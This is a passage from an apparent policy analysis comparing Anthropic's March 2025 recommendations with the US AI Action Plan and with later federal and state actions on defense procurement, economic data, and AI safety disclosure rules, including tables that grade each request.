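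The designation therefore remains in force for the Defense Department and for contractors' work on its behalf. Removal took longer than the 180 days the department had ordered. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) was published on 11 September, nine days after the deadline. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military had also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic collapsed. This continued use is hard to reconcile with a finding of urgent risk, though replacing software during a war is also risky.

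Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two prohibitions the court described. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion. That supports the judges' view in April that the financial harm would be contained, though a smaller supplier that depended on defense work might not have been able to refuse.

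The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from civilian agencies. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available on Amazon's cloud service for US government work. Public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks can use it, and approved customers can use it on data covered by US arms export rules.

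Participants in Anthropic's earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. One of them, the contractor Booz Allen, said one analyst had used an earlier version of Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These figures come from the participants, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. The launch shows that Anthropic still sees a federal market for its models, but it doesn't show how many agencies are buying them.

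| Request | Counterpart in the plan | Verdict on the plan | Government action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have OMB work with Congress on money, procurement and program obstacles | A procurement toolbox under GSA and OMB, with no budget and no role for Congress | Changed | Partly carried out on procurement, through GSA's platform; unclear on the budget |
| Remove regulatory and procedural barriers across agencies | OMB-led review of rules that hinder AI, and a council of chief AI officers | Adopted | Partly carried out: the June 2026 memorandum orders faster procurement for national security agencies |
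| Have defense and intelligence agencies use existing authorities fully | Defense workflows to automate, training and a proving ground | Changed | Ordered in large part by the June 2026 memorandum, while the Defense Department excluded Anthropic |
| Start with large civilian programs, such as tax processing and veterans' care | AI pilots at high-impact public services | Adopted | Unclear |
| Add AI to every task in which staff process text, images, audio or video (headline goal, outside the 30 requests) | Access to frontier language models for all employees whose work could benefit | Changed | Partly carried out: shared platforms at GSA and the Defense Department |
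| Use the October 2024 memorandum (outside the 30 requests) | None | Ignored | Reversed: Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| Form a defense and intelligence working group on procurement rules (outside the 30 requests) | None | Ignored | Replaced in part by the June 2026 order that agencies update their own processes |

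## Measuring what AI does to the economy

The last area in Anthropic's recommendations, economic monitoring, concerns information the government lacks. Three of the five requests would change what federal statisticians ask households and businesses. The other two concern how computing power relates to growth and how AI might alter the tax base. Anthropic offered all five only as ideas worth "exploring".

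In the plan, the White House agreed that the government should monitor AI's effect on jobs, but it adopted none of the five requests. It preferred to analyze data that agencies already had.

### The index behind the requests

Anthropic modeled its requests on its own Economic Index, which it launched in February 2025. The index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of more than 900 occupations and their tasks. If someone asks Claude to debug a program, for example, the index can match the conversation to a task listed for software developers. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) reports that software development and writing made up about half of the usage in the first edition. In 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks.

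The index covers only people who use Claude, and Anthropic acknowledged that its data and method had limits. Anthropic can count how often people ask Claude to draft contracts, but it can't work out AI's share of contract drafting without knowing how much of it Americans do. O*NET doesn't supply that total. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reports that O*NET's occupation profiles are based on an average of 71 observations each and that some of the data date from 2006.

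The survey data Anthropic requested would have helped with both problems by covering users of other AI products and showing how work divides into tasks. It would have made Anthropic's index more useful, but also other researchers' work.

### Which surveys Anthropic wanted to change

Anthropic named two surveys, the American Time Use Survey and the Annual Business Survey. The table adds two others that matter to the outcome. BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's statistical agency.

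| Survey | Run by | Frequency | Sample | AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Time Use Survey | BLS, with Census Bureau interviewers | Interviews all year, yearly results | Roughly 8,000 people a year | None reported |
| Annual Business Survey | Census Bureau | Yearly | 300,000 to 850,000 businesses | In some years |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | 1.2 million businesses, in panels of about 200,000 | In every round since 2023 |
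| Current Population Survey | BLS and Census Bureau | Monthly | More than 65,000 households | None |

Anthropic's first request was to add to the Time Use Survey questions about AI that would separate personal from professional use and record the type of task and the system. Respondents to this survey recount the previous day, activity by activity. It could capture AI use at home, which business surveys miss, but it records paid work in large blocks with little detail, so questions about tasks at work would need a new module. Goldschlag considers the Current Population Survey, which has a much larger sample, the natural place for questions about individual use.

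The second request was for the Annual Business Survey to collect more detail on the types of AI that businesses use and the tasks they use them for, and to separate language models from other AI products. The third was for the survey to collect data on workers' tasks in a form compatible with O*NET.

### What a yes-or-no question misses

Two insurers that each employ ten claims clerks could both answer yes when asked whether they use AI, even if they use it very differently. At the first, the clerks might use a chatbot to polish letters. At the second, AI might read the claim forms and enter the details, which used to take each clerk 16 hours of a 40-hour week.

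A question about tasks would show that the second insurer has automated 160 hours of work a week, the equivalent of four full-time jobs. If the question used O*NET's task descriptions, an analyst could also look up which other occupations spend time entering data from forms, and so where the same change might come next. The analyst would still need the insurer's employment records to learn whether four clerks lose their jobs, because the insurer might process more claims or move the clerks to disputed cases.

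The Census Bureau has learned more about AI's effects on businesses by adding to the regular yes-or-no question in its Business Trends survey. It has run two temporary supplements on AI, the second in late 2025 and early 2026. Among businesses that used AI, 44% said it augmented workers, 10% had automated tasks with it and 11% had created new tasks, according to research that Goldschlag summarizes. Of those that had automated tasks, 71% said they had automated only a few. More than 95% of businesses reported no effect on employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. A small share of businesses can still employ many people, so these figures do not rule out a larger effect on workers.

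Anthropic's submission does not mention the Business Trends survey, although the survey's first AI supplement had finished a year earlier. The survey publishes results every two weeks, so it was better suited to a company that expected rapid change.

### Existing data or new data

The White House's plan recommends that BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis study AI's effect on the labor market "by using data they already collect", such as that survey's figures on AI adoption. The agencies could then analyze adoption, job creation, displacement and wages.

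The advantages are speed and continuity. Businesses have no extra forms to complete, and a long series lets analysts compare the years before and after a technology spreads. New questions take longer because agencies must test them and get OMB's approval. The AI questions in the 2023 Annual Business Survey covered 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024. On that timetable, questions added to the 2026 survey would produce results in autumn 2027, when powerful AI might already exist according to Anthropic's forecast.

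Analysis can't replace data that nobody collected, so analysts usually rank occupations by their *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle do, and then compare employment. BLS did this in May 2026. Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reports that employment in 18 highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. AI may have caused part of that gap, but the comparison doesn't show whether the employers involved used any AI. Outsourcing or a weak market for particular services could produce the same numbers.

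Goldschlag points out that the longer a business has used AI, the harder it is for the business to separate AI's effects from those of its other investments. A survey in 2028 therefore could not fully reconstruct what managers would have known in 2025.

For these reasons, the first three requests count as ignored. The second was the hardest to judge because the plan does cover business adoption of AI. But the White House recommended making more use of the answers to existing questions, while Anthropic wanted the questions themselves improved. The closest item to the third request is a NIST-led effort to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare. That would show how well AI performs a task, but not how many people spend their day on it.

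The plan's largest addition is an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department. The hub would publish recurring analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact, which fits Anthropic's general aim of preparing for major change. The White House also recommended state-run pilot programs and funding to rapidly retrain workers displaced by AI. Anthropic had not requested retraining but praised it on the day the plan appeared. Its statement mentioned the Economic Index but not the surveys or the tax base.

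### Changes to the surveys since the plan

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened the regular AI question in its Business Trends survey. The bureau had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and then began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only for bookkeeping would count under the new wording.

The reported share of businesses using AI jumped from 10% to 17%, mostly because the survey's wording changed. Growth since then is more informative. The share reached 18% in February 2026 and about 22% by July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Small changes between survey rounds mean little because only 10 to 15% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacts reply, which is 20,000 to 30,000 per panel.

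The new wording measures adoption better, but the question still allows only a yes or no answer. In June 2026 Goldschlag was still recommending that the Annual Business Survey include AI questions every year. Beech's review of federal sources, published in August, identifies no data on AI adoption in the Time Use Survey, but the review covers only adoption by firms.

### The Workforce Research Hub

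The Labor Department spent 2026 preparing the Hub. In April its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said it would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. He hoped the Hub would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work".

By July, the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page named 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Walmart, that had promised data and insights. Anthropic, which already publishes this kind of data, was not among them. The page still described the Hub's work in the future tense and listed no publications.

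In late August Keith Sonderling, the acting Labor Secretary, said that "the government does not have the data" and that large companies did. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that he had signed agreements with many technology companies and promised to make the findings public. His remark is in tension with the plan's recommendation to rely on data the agencies already collect.

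Company data can be detailed and arrive quickly. But they describe each company's own customers, who may not resemble the country, and a company can stop sharing when it no longer benefits. AI developers also have a commercial interest in the findings about job losses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes linking developers' usage figures to data on employment, earnings and hiring by occupation, and adding AI questions to federal surveys. Researchers could use the surveys to check the companies' figures.

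### Pressure from Congress and strain at BLS

In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including job losses and job creation. Nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter in the spring, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). They wanted the agencies to ask businesses how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI.

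Members of Congress have also proposed several bills:

- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require data on AI adoption, better employment forecasts and the disclosure of layoffs related to AI, according to a summary in AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025).
- The Workforce Transparency Act would give agencies 180 days to set up a way for companies to report voluntarily how AI is changing work. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters.
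- A bill from Senators Kelly, Banks and Young, U.S. Senate's *To authorize certain labor market data collection activities* (2026), aims to improve how federal agencies measure AI's effects on the workforce.
- The AWARE Act would have BLS compile statistics on AI adoption. It has passed a House committee, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.

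Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. The main disagreement is over whether to compel companies to report. A legal duty would reach employers that ignore surveys. But managers may not know whether AI caused a layoff, and they may have reasons to blame AI or avoid mentioning it. *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (Kertai, 2026) favors expanding existing surveys over imposing new duties on business, partly because AI can change a job without removing it.

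BLS would have to do much of this work in difficult circumstances. Response rates to its surveys have fallen sharply. Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in summer 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging data. The Senate did not confirm her successor, Brett Matsumoto, until August 2026. BLS is also moving its state figures on job openings and turnover from monthly to yearly releases, according to a Census Bureau notice on Newsroom America. Goldschlag and the nine senators had wanted AI questions added to the survey behind those figures because it counts hires and layoffs almost as they happen.

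### Computing power and the tax base

Anthropic expected computing power to become a more important driver of growth, so its fourth request was for the White House to track how investment in AI computing relates to economic performance. This relationship is hard to measure. When an American company imports $1 billion of AI chips, national accounts record $1 billion of investment and subtract $1 billion of imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Any benefit appears later and often in another industry, for example when a law firm handles more cases with the same staff.

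The plan contains no matching proposal, so the request counts as ignored. The Census Bureau has since taken a small step by including spending on AI technologies in its Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025, but as of mid-2026 it had published only the survey's 2023 results. Spending figures would also cover only one side of the relationship Anthropic wanted to track.

Fifth, Anthropic asked the White House to work with Congress and have agencies examine how AI might change the national tax base. The federal government depends heavily on taxes on wages. On a salary of $100,000, the worker and the employer together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare. If the employer replaces that worker with software and keeps $100,000 as extra profit, it owes $21,000 in federal corporate tax, but this goes to the general budget. The effect on total revenue depends on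 the worker's lost income tax, any new job the worker finds and how much tax shareholders pay on the profit.

The plan does not mention the subject, so this request also counts as ignored. Its one tax measure for workers would clarify that employers can pay for AI training tax-free. It is unclear whether any agency has since taken up the study. The bills described above deal with jobs and adoption, and would supply some of the evidence for it.

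### What the data still cannot answer

Even the share of businesses that use AI remains uncertain. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from an executive survey that counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as language models.

Federal data also cannot show what happens to workers after their employer adopts AI. The Census Bureau holds both the survey answers on AI and a database that tracks workers from job to job, but Beech notes that the two are not linked. The database also leaves out occupations. Goldschlag suggests adding them from tax returns, which would require agencies to share more data. The plan may help, because its chapter on scientific datasets calls for overdue OMB rules on statistical agencies' access to federal data.

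This currently matters most for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used private payroll records to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Other researchers, using job postings and career profiles, found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One study found that working from home explained the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did. The Current Population Survey samples too few people to settle the question for a group as narrow as young programmers.

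Freelancers are even harder to track because unemployment insurance and wage records mostly cover employees, so a writer who loses clients to a chatbot may never appear in either. On 2 December 2026, a task force of Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, both partners in the Hub, included labor data among its 19 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

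| Request | Counterpart in the plan | Verdict on the plan | Government action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey | None | Ignored | No sign of new questions |
| Ask about types of AI and tasks in the Annual Business Survey | Analysis of adoption data that agencies already collect | Ignored | Not yearly as of June 2026; the Census Bureau broadened a yes-or-no question and ran a detailed supplement in another survey |
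| Collect data on workers' tasks that are compatible with O*NET | None; the nearest item is NIST-led work on AI's productivity at realistic tasks | Ignored | Unclear |
| Track how investment in AI computing relates to economic performance | None | Ignored | A small step: a question on AI spending in a survey for 2025 |
| Examine how AI could reshape the tax base | None | Ignored | Unclear |
| Improve federal data on AI adoption and its economic effects (headline goal, outside the 30 requests) | Studies using existing data, and the AI Workforce Research Hub | Changed | Partly carried out: better adoption figures and 41 partners for the Hub, which had listed no publications by July 2026 |

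## A common standard for what AI companies disclose

On the last page of the submission, outside the 30 requests, Anthropic urged the administration to find ways to "encourage" AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models and protect them from theft. It hoped the companies would agree on a common standard for these disclosures, which would make it easier for the federal government to get the information it needed.

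Nothing in the plan corresponds to this recommendation, so it counts as ignored. States wrote the first binding disclosure rules instead, and the administration spent much of the following year trying to limit what states could require.

### Why the appeal was so mild

Anthropic called the matter "essential", but worded its request so loosely that a White House official could have met it by giving a speech. It named no agency, set no deadline or penalty, and didn't specify whether companies should inform the public or only officials. In several of the 30 requests, Anthropic was much firmer and told the administration to "direct" a named agency to act.

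The submission doesn't explain the difference, so any motive is an inference. The most likely explanation is the audience, the Trump administration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training, protection of model weights and safety tests, almost exactly the subjects of Anthropic's appeal. A request for compulsory disclosure could have looked like a request to restore that order, which Trump had revoked, and might have lost Anthropic goodwill it needed for its other proposals.

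Anthropic held a stronger view at the time. *The case for targeted regulation*, its October 2024 post, argued for a legal duty to publish safety policies, and a footnote in the submission cites it. Anthropic may also have left the idea off its list because a general disclosure duty would probably have needed a new law, but this explanation is weaker because some of the 30 requests also depended on Congress.

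### State laws in the plan

The plan's closest items to a disclosure standard are a requirement that federally funded researchers disclose certain datasets that AI models use in the research, and a call for agencies to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. Neither would reveal how a developer tests its models or protects their weights.

The plan does address the states, which were the most likely source of binding rules. The White House recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make that funding less effective. It also wants the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work. But it says in the same chapter that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do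 not unduly restrict innovation.

The plan doesn't define "prudent", so a state that wanted developers to publish their test results could not have known whether it was putting grants at risk. Still, putting grants at risk was milder than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had just considered. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

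On the day the plan appeared, Anthropic said it "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency. It wanted a single national standard and shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of laws. But it called a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws too blunt, and it wanted states to remain free to protect their citizens against powerful AI if the federal government failed to act.

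### The standard Anthropic proposed

On 7 July 2025, 16 days before the plan, Anthropic published its own standard in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It proposed legal duties in place of the encouragement Anthropic had recommended in March. These duties could apply at federal, state or international level, but only to the largest developers.

A covered company would have to publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces serious risks, and certify that it follows the framework. When it released a model, it would also have to publish a system card summarizing its tests, the results and any safeguards the tests showed were needed. It could redact sensitive details from both documents. Lying about compliance would break the law. According to Learnopoly's *Anthropic offers a targeted transparency framework for border AI systems*, an attorney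 general could seek penalties, but a company would first have 30 days to correct a violation.

Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) concluded that transparency alone was "not sufficient for advanced AI" and proposed a much stricter version.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest developers; possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
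| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; models acting against their developers' intentions | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these risks |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework and system cards | The same, plus a risk report at least every six months |
| What it reports to the government | No regular reports listed | Serious incidents within 15 days, and an annual certificate of compliance |
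| Who checks | The company certifies itself | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Enforcement | Penalties, with time to correct violations | Penalties that grow with global revenue and repeated violations, and options for blocking dangerous models |

The June version also covered protection against theft, which the March appeal had included but the July announcement had not listed among its required disclosures. Developers would describe their security in general terms to the public and in detail to a government agency on request.

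### Checkable promises or extra paperwork

Supporters of disclosure rules see them as a modest way to let others check safety claims. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described transparency as a "light-touch" approach. Disclosure rules do not require the government to decide which tests are best, which is useful because testing methods can go out of date within months, as Anthropic argued.

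Suppose a developer promises to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its system card must then summarize how it tested for that ability. Outside researchers can look for gaps in the tests and try the released model themselves. An employee who knows the company skipped a test can report a specific violation of the law, which makes it easier to claim whistleblower protection.

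The weakness is that developers write their own commitments. A ban on false statements can reward vague frameworks, because a company that commits to little has little it could misrepresent. Minimum content requirements help, and so would the independent reviews Anthropic added in June 2026, because an evaluator could point out thin reasoning even if every sentence is true.

Opponents worry about the cost of disclosure, which, like the cost of compulsory testing, large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The rules would also have cost Anthropic little, since it already published a safety policy and system cards. Anthropic's proposed exemption for small developers partly answers this objection, but a company with $100 million in revenue is still tiny compared with Google. The June threshold of $500 million better protects smaller companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments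 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that it would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

The cost could also multiply across states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the bill count covers AI bills in general, so neither number is good evidence of what it costs to publish a safety framework.

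CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent duties would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For frontier developers, different definitions of a safety incident would probably cause more trouble than different deadlines, because a company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

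### What states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes it as the country's first set of safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The company endorsed the bill while still calling for a federal framework. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the law would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and would use monetary penalties to hold companies to their published commitments.

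| State measure | Large developers must disclose | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework | The public | In force |
| | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety protocols | The public | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
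| Utah, HB 286 | A safety plan and, for some chatbots, a child protection plan | The public | Failed in the state Senate |
| | Safety incidents, within 15 days | The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Failed in the state Senate |

The White House's response to the Utah bill, which Fiefia wrote, is the best evidence of how the administration understood "prudent" laws. On 12 February 2026, a White House office told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a Utah House committee without dissent. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue, so the White House may have objected to more than disclosure. But the bill regulated only the largest developers and let them write their own safety plans, which suggests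 that the administration would consider few laws on frontier AI prudent.

### The campaign against state AI laws

The administration had moved against state laws more broadly two months earlier. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. The plan had given only general advice about funding, but the order set a specific penalty by cutting off states with "onerous" AI rules from part of a federal broadband program.

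The order directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but it did not itself require companies to disclose anything. This directive was the closest the administration came to the common standard Anthropic wanted, though its purpose was partly to displace state rules. No such standard was in force by early December 2026.

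An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado had by then replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI. Federal and industry pressure can therefore change state laws before courts test the legal theory behind it.

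### Disclosure bills in Congress

The White House asked Congress on 20 March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress has not passed one. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have come closest to a compromise.

They released their first attempt, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It combined audits of the largest developers every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

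The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

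A federal minimum would give the public the same basic information about every covered developer, but companies could still face extra duties in some states. Anthropic's position had moved in the states' favor. In June 2026 it wrote that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal system at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and only in the areas that system covered.

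Any agreement will probably have to wait for the new Congress in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may still move faster than Congress.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the government encourages companies to agree on standards among themselves. The March 2025 appeal proposed a similar method, but the accord asks companies to share different information.

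Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Both the internal team and the outside auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of these steps involves reporting to the government or the public.

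A board that receives an honest outside assessment may well fix problems that managers would prefer to ignore. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also said the audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. That confidence is harder to justify while outsiders cannot read the findings or learn what the auditor was allowed to examine. The government has a similar problem with its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

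The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to agree on what to publish, but the accord does not require it. Anthropic's June proposal would have required the outside evaluator to publish its review, but the accord Anthropic signed three months later leaves publication optional.

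## How much of the overlap can be credited to Anthropic

On the day the White House published the plan, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission. The two texts overlap, but that does not show that the plan took those ideas from the submission. OSTP could draw on more than 10,000 public comments and the administration's own ideas, and many commenters wanted the same things as Anthropic.

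### Three tests of influence

How much credit Anthropic deserves for an action in the plan depends on how likely that action was to appear without Anthropic's submission. Suppose, using invented figures, that faster permits had a 95% chance of appearing without the submission and a 97% chance with it. Their inclusion would then be almost no evidence that the submission had an effect. If an unusual idea had a 5% chance without the submission and a 40% chance with it, its inclusion would be much stronger evidence.

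Nobody can measure these probabilities, but three questions help to estimate them:

1. Was the action already government policy before 6 March 2025? If so, the drafters did not need Anthropic to suggest it.
2. Did other respondents ask for it? If so, Anthropic has to share any credit with them.
3. Does the plan repeat wording or a detail that is distinctive of Anthropic's submission? This is the only one of the three tests that can count strongly in the company's favor.

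The tests can miss influence. A drafter may take an idea and rewrite it completely, and companies also talk to officials in person. Other respondents may have got an idea from Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a Washington advocacy group, cited Anthropic's October 2024 post on regulation to support its warning that AI models may soon be able to design cyberattacks and pathogens. When the group asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute, it was partly passing on Anthropic's argument.

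### The tests applied to five requests

**Permitting.** Anthropic can claim very little credit for the plan's permitting measures. The administration had declared an energy emergency weeks before Anthropic (2025) wrote to it, so the general policy was already in place. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for permitting and transmission reform, and called a potential lack of new energy supply the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. Just Security, which compared the main submissions, reports that OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed special zones with partial exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act. Those proposals are closer to the plan's exemptions from environmental review than anything in Anthropic's request, which names no law.

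**Federal land.** President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025 had already told the Defense and Energy departments to identify sites on their land for AI data centers, together with new power generation. Anthropic's request and the plan both pair data centers with power plants, but Biden's order had already done so. Americans for Responsible Innovation treated leases of federal sites as already in prospect, and wanted laboratories that took them to undergo simulated cyberattacks by the intelligence agencies.

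**CAISI evaluations.** The AI Safety Institute existed before March 2025, but nobody outside the administration could be sure it would survive, so support from industry may have mattered more here than on permits. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact for companies that volunteered to work with the government. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the administration to keep the institute but refocus it, according to Just Security.

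One passage in the plan resembles OpenAI's submission more than Anthropic's. OpenAI proposed comparing American AI with that of adversaries and checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Under the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI is to assess American and adversary systems and look for "malign foreign influence" and possible backdoors. Even this match may be indirect, because in June the Commerce Department had already told CAISI to look for backdoors. The plan omits Anthropic's more distinctive proposal, a protocol for systematic testing. Most likely, Anthropic was one of several groups that helped preserve the institute.

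**Staff access to language models** was part of Anthropic's headline goal rather than one of its 30 requests. The government had no general mandate for such access in March 2025. Other companies also wanted more federal use of AI. OpenAI called current use "unacceptably low", according to Just Security, and Lima-Strong reports that IBM wanted to centralize the use of AI assistants across agencies. Anthropic was unusually ambitious in wanting an assistant for every government worker, and the plan comes close to that in scope. But Anthropic wanted agencies to begin with an inventory of tasks, which the plan leaves out. The company has a reasonable claim to some influence, though universal access is also an obvious thing for a White House to propose.

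**Intelligence on foreign AI projects.** Of the five requests, this is the one for which Anthropic has the strongest claim to credit. Anthropic wanted the government to "elevate collection and analysis" of adversaries' AI development, and the plan would have agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on it. The closest proposals from other respondents were about supporting industry instead. OpenAI wanted classified threat intelligence for companies, Google wanted more threat sharing with industry, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the intelligence agencies to help laboratories protect themselves.

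Still, "collect" and "prioritize" are common words in discussions of intelligence. The October 2024 National Security Memorandum had also ordered a review of intelligence priorities concerning foreign threats to the American AI industry. The resulting priorities are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies were already doing what Anthropic proposed.

| Matched request | Government policy before 6 March 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Research and advocacy groups | Anthropic's distinctive wording or detail in the plan |
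|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster federal permits | Yes | Yes, with partial exemptions from environmental review | Yes, with transmission reform | CNAS: yes, in special zones | None |
| Federal land for data centers and power | Yes, under a Biden order | Related: special zones for data centers | Not among its energy proposals | Americans for Responsible Innovation: security tests for laboratories on federal sites | None that Biden's order lacked |
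| National security evaluations by CAISI | Partly: the institute existed, with an uncertain future | Yes, through a "reimagined" institute | Yes, through protocols developed with industry | Americans for Responsible Innovation, CNAS and CSET: yes | None; one passage is closer to OpenAI's |
| Language models for federal staff | No general mandate | Related: faster federal adoption of frontier AI | Related: several suppliers and simpler procurement | CNAS: fuller use of AI by the military | The near-universal scope |
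| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Unclear, because the priorities are secret | Related: threat intelligence for companies | Related: more threat sharing | Americans for Responsible Innovation: intelligence agencies' help for laboratories | Similar verbs, in common use |

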